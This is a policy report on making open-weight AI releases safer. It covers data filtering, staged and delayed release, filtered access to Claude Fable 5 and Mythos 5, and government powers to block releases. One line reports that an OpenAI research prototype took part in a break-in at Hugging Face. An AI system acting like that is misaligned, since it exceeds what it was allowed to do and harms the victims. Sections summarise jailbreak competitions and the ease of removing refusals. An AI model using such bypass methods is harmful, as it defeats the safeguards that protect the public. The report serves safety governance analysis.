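O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus spreads between mammals, and fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere, such as rudeness. When other teams removed rude and abusive text from the training data, some of their models became easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

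Specialised biology fits the first description fairly well. The relevant papers use distinctive words, so a filter can find them, and most users of a general assistant will never miss them. The line between dangerous and harmless material is not perfectly clear, since laboratory methods and chemistry have many harmless uses, but a developer can remove a good deal before ordinary users notice.

Hacking is different because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code closely, understand what the computer will do with it, and notice a case the programmer forgot, just as it does when fixing bugs. To carry out a whole attack, it must also follow a long plan and recover from mistakes, as it would in any large software project. Extra training in hacking hardly improved the hacking ability of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so leaving such training out might not weaken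 a model much either.

The GRAM results don't settle the matter, although one of the modules was for cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues trained it on security research papers and left ordinary code in the core. Their test shows that the model became worse at predicting the text of security papers, but not that it lost the ability to break into computers. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap heavily. Casper and colleagues likewise count the overlap between attack and defence in computer security as an unsolved problem for data filtering.

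Even cleanly removing a model's knowledge of attacks would have a drawback, because the victim of a break-in may need an open-weight model that understands them, as Hugging Face did.

### The problems still to solve

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, and group them by the stage of a model's life at which they arise.

| Stage | Problems | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
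| Choosing the training data | 3 | Filtering works for some harms and not others; filters make mistakes across languages, images and huge datasets; a model may infer dangerous things from harmless text |
| Training against tampering | 3 | Safeguards fail after several hundred steps; false beliefs are hard to implant without side effects; models can use dangerous information they look up |
| Testing altered models | 4 | No standard tests exist; nobody knows which alterations give the worst case; there are too many attacks to try and too many models to check |
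| Releasing in stages | 3 | Users may reconstruct parts that the developer withholds; dividing a model between two machines slows it down; special hardware and encryption are impractical for large models |
| Tracing models afterwards | 3 | Common alterations erase hidden marks; working out which model came from which is slow; proving how a developer trained a model costs too much |

In one compromise from the work on staged release, users get most of a model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own machines, so the developer could still cut a user off. But the user's and developer's machines must exchange data for every token, and a user who sees enough of that traffic may be able to rebuild the missing layers. Encrypting the model would avoid some of these problems, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and the largest open-weight models have trillions.

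Tracing could help investigators learn which model a criminal had used, and so make it easier to judge whether earlier releases did harm, but it would not stop an attack. A mark that survives fine-tuning and compression would be especially useful, because nearly everyone who adapts a model does one or the other.

Casper and colleagues checked the documents for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found little of this work reported. The documents for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only those for gpt-oss reported tests of what an attacker could turn the model into. None mentioned staged release, tracing or training against tampering. Developers may do more than they report, and practice has changed since then, as Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 shows. But Casper and colleagues suggest that companies neglect this work because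 they have little to gain from a safeguard that is expensive to develop and that someone will eventually break.

### How much protection the best methods give

The evidence is strongest that safeguards protect against people without expert knowledge who want help with dangerous biology. If the developer has filtered the training data well, removing the model's refusals won't supply the missing knowledge, so such a person would have to find good material and train the model on it. Adding circuit breaking helps against someone who only types requests. An attacker with the right documents and some skill might overcome both safeguards in a day or two, with less than a few hundred dollars of computing.

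Filtering one model's training data achieves little, however, if attackers can switch to a model trained on virology. Several large companies say they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell which leading models have this protection.

No safeguard built into published weights has been shown to stop a determined attacker from using a model for hacking. Better filtering is unlikely to change that soon, because developers are competing to make their models better at programming.

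## What makes a restriction on release meaningful

No safeguard inside published weights reliably stops a determined attacker, so a developer that wants to keep a dangerous ability from such an attacker has to restrict who gets the model, when, or in what form. The six main restrictions are licence terms that forbid harmful use, a delay before publication, staged release, access for vetted users only, hosted access with filters, and not publishing at all.

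### Five tests

There is no agreed standard for comparing these restrictions. The five tests below are only a way of ordering the arguments.

A restriction should constrain people who mean harm, since one that only well-meaning people obey protects nobody. It should still work after the model has been copied. It should depend on a model's measured ability, so that it exempts the small, harmless models that account for most downloads. Someone other than the developer should be able to check why the restriction exists and whether it works, because a company can describe a commercial decision as a safety measure. The burden on honest users should be proportionate to the harm the restriction prevents.

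Some of these tests matter more than others. A restriction that doesn't bind hostile people has failed, even if it is cheap and well documented. A restriction that stops working once copies appear can still be useful if people use the time before then well.

| Restriction | Binds a person who means harm? | Holds once copies exist? | Does measured ability trigger it? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to honest users |
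|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | No | Only against holders a court can reach | Rarely | The wording, but hardly the use | Low |
| Delay before publication | Until it ends | No | Sometimes | The date, but seldom the reason | Low if short |
| Staged release | Until the last stage | No | Roughly, if size stands in for ability | Partly, through research partners | Moderate and temporary |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Mostly | Yes, if the weights stay secure | It can | Little, if the developer picks the users | High for those left out |
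| Hosted access with filters | Mostly | Yes, if the weights stay secure | It can | Partly, since outsiders can attack the filters | Blocked requests and less privacy |
| No publication, model kept in-house | Yes, until a substitute appears | Yes, if the weights stay secure | Only the developer knows | Hardly | High |

Keeping a model in-house prevents misuse by outsiders but not loss of control. OpenAI's research prototype had no outside users when it took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

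### Licence terms

Many developers publish weights under a licence that lists forbidden uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face had a licence from the best-known family of this kind, RAIL, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. Developers add, drop and reword the clauses, so the forbidden uses differ between models. As the paper's title suggests, nobody has good tools for checking whether users comply with the licences.

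Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use. Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. A licence lets a developer sue, which helps only if the developer learns who broke the terms and can take them to court. The threat of a lawsuit will not deter a ransomware gang that already risks prison.

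Licences influence companies that can be located and have reputations to protect. A developer could, for example, require hosting companies to filter requests and withdraw permission from those that don't. That would protect against people who misuse a published model through a reputable host, but not against anyone who runs it themselves.

### GPT-2 and release by size

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, hoping to limit the mass production of convincing fake text. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the larger versions, including the largest before it was published.

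Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the largest version. The last doubling in size hardly changed how credible readers found the writing, so size was only a rough guide to danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

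The delay did not produce a good defence. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If a detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, and machines wrote 1% of a million posts, it would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500, so people would have written 84% of the flagged posts.

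The delay also did not keep the ability from skilled groups. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Others had published larger language models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give later developers a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating some. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released its own model in stages, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

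The staged release took little effort and was worth doing as a rehearsal. OpenAI said in August that it could still change its plan in response to a partner's findings or malicious use of the version it had just published, so the research at least had a chance of affecting the outcome. But OpenAI chose the partners and judged their findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. With such a board, auditors would have less reason to fear losing access for reporting something unflattering.

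### When a delay is worth something

Delaying a release can protect people if tests run during the delay could change the decision to publish, or if defenders use the time to prepare.

The value of testing depends on what the developer would do with a bad result. Suppose tests have a 5% chance of revealing a danger that would cause $2 billion of harm after release. If the developer would then withhold the model, the tests prevent $100 million of harm on average. If it would release the model anyway, as Z.ai may have intended with GLM-5.3, the tests prevent harm only if defenders learn from them.

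Commey works out how likely defenders are to benefit. Chosen defenders get the model first, and the public gets it after a window of τ years. The window gives a defender an exclusive head start only if the defender finishes putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ a year, and attackers find substitutes at an average rate of λ, the probability of this is

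p = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the attacker without a deadline, and the second is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 a year for defenders, who need about five months on average, and 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, who need about a year.

| Length of the window | Chance that a defender is ready in time |
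|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% |
| Three months | 42% |
| Six months | 60% |
| One year | 70% |
| No limit | 72% |

On these assumptions, a two-week delay achieves almost nothing, while a six-month delay achieves most of what any delay could. If defenders are much slower than attackers, a longer delay hardly helps. In another of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so a one-year delay succeeds 11% of the time and an endless one would do no better. If both sides need about five months, which is roughly how far AISI found open-weight models trailing closed ones, the chance of success can't exceed 50% however long the delay, though faster repairs would raise that limit.

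Commey's comparison of four release policies covered 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with removable safeguards was best in 44% of them, publication after a window for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities. Widening the range raised permanent control's share to 32%, and narrowing it reduced the share to 8%. The effect of casual misuse is more informative than the overall shares. Permanent control was best in only 2.5% of the cases with the least casual misuse, but in 38% of those with the most. The case for keeping a model closed therefore depends heavily on how much harm unskilled people could do with it.

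### Mythos Preview and access for defenders only

Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's partners access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The partners included large technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic restricted the model because of its measured ability to find security flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

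Anthropic tied wider release of such models to a condition instead of a date. It would first have to develop safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine these on a less dangerous model. A condition is better than a date because a date can pass while the danger remains. But Anthropic also decided when it had met the condition.

The restriction kept attackers from downloading the model or sending it requests. Project Glasswing's partners used the time to find flaws, but repairs came much more slowly. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. One aim was to repair flaws in widely used projects, where the programme had been weakest.

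Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's findings despite the secrecy. For flaws that maintainers had not yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text since it published the hash. Until then, the hash can't show whether the flaw is real or serious. VulnCheck examined the revealed findings and counted 18 that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. It also calculated that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of all its findings to maintainers.

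The choice of partners is harder to defend. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was also vetting security researchers for access to its models. Two private companies were deciding which hospitals, banks and governments could use the best tools to search their own software for flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give defenders preferential access, had called for principled guidelines on sorting users into tiers, specific identity checks, and a better map of which organisations the software supply chain depends on most.

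In October 2026 Anthropic opened an expanded access programme with three levels, to which security teams can apply. Applications are fairer than lobbying, especially if the company publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants appeal. In April Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model as two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters against dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had no filters against hacking requests, and only Glasswing's partners could use it. The two differed only in the software around the model and in who had access.

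When Fable 5's filters detect hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most affected users were probably honest. If the filters interrupt 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 is hostile, at least 39 of every 40 interrupted sessions belong to honest users.

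These false alarms are partly deliberate. In a later post, Anthropic divided security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building attacks, breaking into a system to test it | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
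| Benign | Repairing known flaws, studying logs after an attack | Allow |

The margin makes it harder for attackers to disguise a request, because even an ambiguous one will probably trigger the filter. But professionals who test companies' defences can't use Fable 5 for much of that work without special approval. Even the boundary of the benign category is hard to get right, as Hugging Face found when closed models' safeguards stopped it from studying its attack logs.

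Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the filters in a public competition without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. AISI, however, made progress towards one in a short trial. Amazon's researchers then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report still led to US export controls that took both products offline for part of June.

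Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter applied to every Fable 5 user at once, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Honest users faced other drawbacks too. Anthropic began to keep all business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, which makes the models less suitable for a law firm or hospital with strict data rules. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* argued that a few misplaced elements were damaging an otherwise comprehensive safety policy. The first filters also diverted most biology and chemistry questions, until Anthropic narrowed them to let more harmless ones through.

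Anthropic has also drafted a scale for the severity of a jailbreak, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to discover. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can find it.

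The example also shows that filters on a closed model stay useful only until an unfiltered model has the same capabilities. For Fable 5, that period lasted less than five months, until Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Tying openness to demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues argue that a developer should have to show that a model is safe enough before publishing its weights. Government institutes such as AISI would set danger thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. The developer would then make a safety case consisting of precise claims about the model, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two.

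A model below the thresholds could be fully open, as most are now. If a model above them had clear scientific value, the developer could allow downloads only by researchers whose credentials it had checked, as some medical databases do. Other people could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can use the model without getting its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too dangerous for any level of openness.

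This approach does well on three of the tests because measured ability determines the level of access, outsiders can examine the safety case, and makers of ordinary models face little extra burden. Its weakness is checked downloads, because the copies can leak. If each laboratory with a copy has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18% with 20 laboratories and 87% with 200. Whereas a leaked medical record harms the patient, a leaked model gives everyone the ability that the thresholds were supposed to contain. A sandbox is therefore much safer for the most dangerous models, although some research requires direct access to the weights.

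The proposal also needs broad participation. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general ability, although the two companies were not measuring the same thing.

### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues instead that developers should normally be free to publish and that each party should answer for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing the model and deciding to release it, and distributors for the integrity of the files. Companies that build products with the model would be responsible for what it can access, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where car makers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol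 all have their own duties.

Buytaert argues that a government should block a release only with clear evidence that publication would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. By "catastrophic" Buytaert means mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but thought one would eventually appear.

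A government should block a release only if doing so would reduce harm, because a symbolic ban would impose burdens without protecting anyone. But this test can fail when the government applies it to one release at a time. Suppose two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models. Blocking only one would achieve nothing, because the other developer would still publish, so both releases would be allowed even though blocking both would have prevented the harm. A government should instead ask what a rule covering every developer within its reach would achieve. Such a rule may still achieve very little if an equivalent model is about to come from a country outside that reach.

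The two proposals differ most over the burden of proof. If tests left a 5% chance that a model would make a mass-casualty attack much easier, Buytaert would let the developer publish it, because 5% is not clear evidence of danger. Özcan and colleagues would have the developer wait, because it had not shown that the model was safe. Buytaert's default suits harms that people can repair afterwards, including most cybercrime. For help with contagious weapons, where a mistake could kill millions, requiring developers to show safety first seems better.

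### The objection that precaution punishes openness

One objection, from a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (2025), is that precautionary rules burden open developers most, even when the rules apply to everyone. A company that still controls its model can handle licensing, export controls or liability for misuse much more easily than one that has published its weights. Exempting cheap or small models doesn't solve the problem, because an open developer faces the full burden once its models approach the best closed ones. The result, according to the commentary, would be a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rents capable AI from a few companies.

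The commentary also argues that safeguards in the model are overrated, because defences elsewhere can prevent harm, such as banks stopping fraudulent payments. It supports restricting open models only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It acknowledges that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw.

Restrictions on release burden some developers more than others because some are less able to correct a mistake. A rule that requires every developer to explain how it would contain a serious fault discovered after release treats them alike, even if only some have a good answer. Requiring confident evidence of danger before restricting a release also works badly when the release is irreversible, since the most convincing evidence may be an attack that uses the published model. Defences outside the model should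 count to the extent that they work in practice. They are strong against bank fraud, slower against software flaws, and weakest against a new virus.

The commentary was right to insist on evidence, but some of its own evidence is out of date. Its claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was defensible in August 2025, but the tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since shown that it no longer holds for hacking. Its concern about competition is still serious, because closed developers would profit from a vague or expensive rule. A high threshold based on tests of dangerous abilities would partly address that concern, since it would exempt nearly all open-weight models.

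There is also some common ground. The commentary would accept, if necessary, a requirement that developers of the most capable models, open or closed, have them tested by outsiders before release, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document their reasons for releasing them. Outsiders could then check release decisions much better than they can now. But developers would still make those decisions, and could release a model even after a bad test result.

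## Government testing and powers to block a release

A developer can publish a model that outside testers have found dangerous, unless a law forbids it. Governments are now deciding how far to restrict that choice. The mildest rules only require the developer to explain its decision, while the strictest let an official block the release.

| Rule | Who decides on release | With open weights | With developers abroad |
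|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | The developer | Works, because the plan applies before release | Binds companies that want to do business in the country |
| Report incidents | The developer | Works poorly, because the developer can't see how holders use the model | Hard to check |
| Submit to outside tests | The developer, but others know the results | Most useful before release | Officials can test any published model, but only afterwards |
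| Meet a legal duty of care | The developer, and a court may judge the decision later | Works if someone can trace the harm to the model | Hard to enforce without local offices or assets |
| Obey an order not to release | The government | Works only before release | Reaches local hosts and business users, but not foreign download sites |

A safety plan, such as Meta's voluntary framework, sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Once a law requires a plan, officials can fine a company that doesn't follow the one it wrote. Incident reporting works better for closed models, because the developer of an open-weight model may learn of an attack only through the news, or not at all.

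Once the weights of a foreign model are published, a government can download and test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But by the time it has results, everyone else has access to the model too. To test a model before its weights are published, a government needs the developer's help or a hosted version, like the one British and American officials used to test Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due.

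A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm it can foresee. A developer that publishes weights has to take nearly all of these precautions before release, so a court might reasonably expect it to test the model more, including versions with the refusals removed.

An order blocking a model's release works only if the developer receives it before the upload, which may take only a few hours. Officials therefore need advance notice, which Chinese developers are not required to give American officials.

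### Voluntary review in the United States

In October 2023 President Biden issued an order on AI that asked, among other things, for advice on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave its advice in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting their publication, and advised the government to monitor the risks, build the expertise to judge them and be ready to act if the evidence changed. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

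The NTIA's advice was reasonable for 2024 models, but the evidence on hacking has since changed a great deal, as the tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro show.

The Trump administration at first avoided restrictions, but Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Mythos Preview alarmed officials. In May the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, dating from 2024.

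On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how it works. Security agencies design classified tests of hacking ability to determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government 30 days to examine it before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, get access. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause in the order that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which only Congress could impose.

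Thirty days is long enough to learn something useful, since CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the time is too short. The order also deals mainly with computer security and much less with biology, where society would find it hardest to defend itself.

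The order left the definition of a covered model to a framework due by 1 August. On 4 August, the White House showed a draft to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, added that the review would cover closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open-weight models might face it later if they made a breakthrough.

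The plan seems to have changed within days. On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models in its testing once they reached the level of the best closed ones. The public does not know whether it did so. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the administration finalised the framework in August without releasing it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still counted the choice of models among the things outsiders did not know.

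It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on tests they had seen. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or what happens after a bad result. A small company can't prepare for a review if only its larger competitors have read the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

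The review also may not be voluntary in practice. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls it "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses may fear export controls or another penalty. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline for part of June, but a company that had already published a model's weights could not have complied with a similar order.

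### The FRONTIER Act

Several members of Congress want to replace voluntary review with legal requirements. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill combines several of the five kinds of rule and applies more of them to larger companies.

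The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes rules for three groups of AI developers. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Larger developers would also have to write and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would have to let an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, examine their confidential records at any time.

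The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew the final order after making a new finding of danger. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

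The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would not exempt open weights. Publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification" under the bill. If it does, a company that already sold access to the model would have to reassess the model's risks and publish a new report before or when it released the weights.

The definition of catastrophic risk also partly addresses danger that builds up over many releases. It excludes publicly available information only if the public can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's model gives the same one. But another clause covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's open-weight model makes it publicly available.

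The emergency power is poorly suited to open-weight models. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would cover altered versions of the model, but it probably would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights independently. After publication, an order could therefore stop the developer, and perhaps a cooperating host, from distributing more copies, but most people who already had the weights could continue as before.

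If issued before publication, a provisional order followed by one final order could delay a release by up to 135 days. With the illustrative rates in Commey's formula for delayed releases, a defender who had the model during that time would have about a 52% chance of being ready before attackers, compared with 9% for a two-week delay. But the secretary would have to know about the danger in time. The bill would let most developers publish their report on the day of release, which is soon enough for a hosted model, since the developer can withdraw it, but too late for open weights. A short compulsory notice period before publishing the weights of very capable models would give the secretary time to act, with few drawbacks.

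### Other bills and proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in the same week, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that developers would have to be able to shut their models down completely. Nobody can shut down a model once its weights are published, so the bill, read strictly, would forbid the companies it covers from publishing weights at all.

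The bill would cover few publishers of open weights, though. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. People can use a downloaded model without paying its developer, so even a very popular model may earn too little to qualify. The bill would be very strict with a few open-weight developers and exempt the rest, regardless of what their models could do.

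Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could block certain unsafe models and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would cover the most advanced models and override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text and disagreed about who should test the models.

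The talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee presented a separate plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

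In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

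Requiring a court's approval protects developers from officials who act for political reasons. This is a reasonable safeguard for a hosted model, because the company can still switch the model off after the judge rules. Releasing open weights is irreversible, so the government would have to win its case before the release. It might also struggle to show that the danger was imminent, since months could pass before anyone used the model to cause serious harm. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the order at a hearing within weeks, which suits open weights better.

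The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would use a reward instead of a prohibition. American AI companies want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against security threats. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting this "safe harbor" to companies that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The institute hopes regular American releases would win back users who now build on Chinese models.

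Under this arrangement, outsiders would check models before publication, which few developers now accept. The public would also get more open-weight models, probably including older ones whose abilities attackers could already get elsewhere. But the release schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, as Z.ai's announced date may have done with GLM-5.3. A company that would lose its legal protection by missing a release would have a strong reason to dispute a bad result, so the safe harbour should also protect companies that withhold a model because it failed its evaluation.

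None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### State laws

American states have passed laws faster by requiring less. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest bills resembling what companies already did became law, while the strictest ones failed. California's governor vetoed one of the strictest, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of their models that they controlled, but not other copies, so it would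 have avoided the problem with the Kill Switch Act.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report by the time they release a new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

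Neither law exempts open weights or lets the state stop a release. A developer that had followed its own plan could publish a report describing a serious danger and upload the weights the same day without breaking any rule. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the lack of any emergency power. It also warns that Congress might take years to update a federal version, whereas California can amend its law in any year.

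These laws are still useful because they turn promises such as Meta's into duties. A company can no longer drop a safety commitment without publicly explaining the change. The FRONTIER Act would replace many of the laws' requirements with federal ones. If Congress kept that provision but removed the emergency power, supporters of regulation would lose more than they gained.

### The European Union

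The EU's AI Act explicitly gives open models a limited exemption. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Ordinary developers must keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption frees developers of open models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and a description of the model's structure and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission reads this strictly, so a licence that requires large companies to negotiate separate terms, as some recent Chinese ones do, would not qualify.

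The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others based on their abilities or number of users. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models against attack, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents, a duty examined in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI values these reports because they alert regulators to dangers they would otherwise miss.

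The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese developer with European customers has a reason to comply. If it refused, the Commission could still pressure European hosts and business users.

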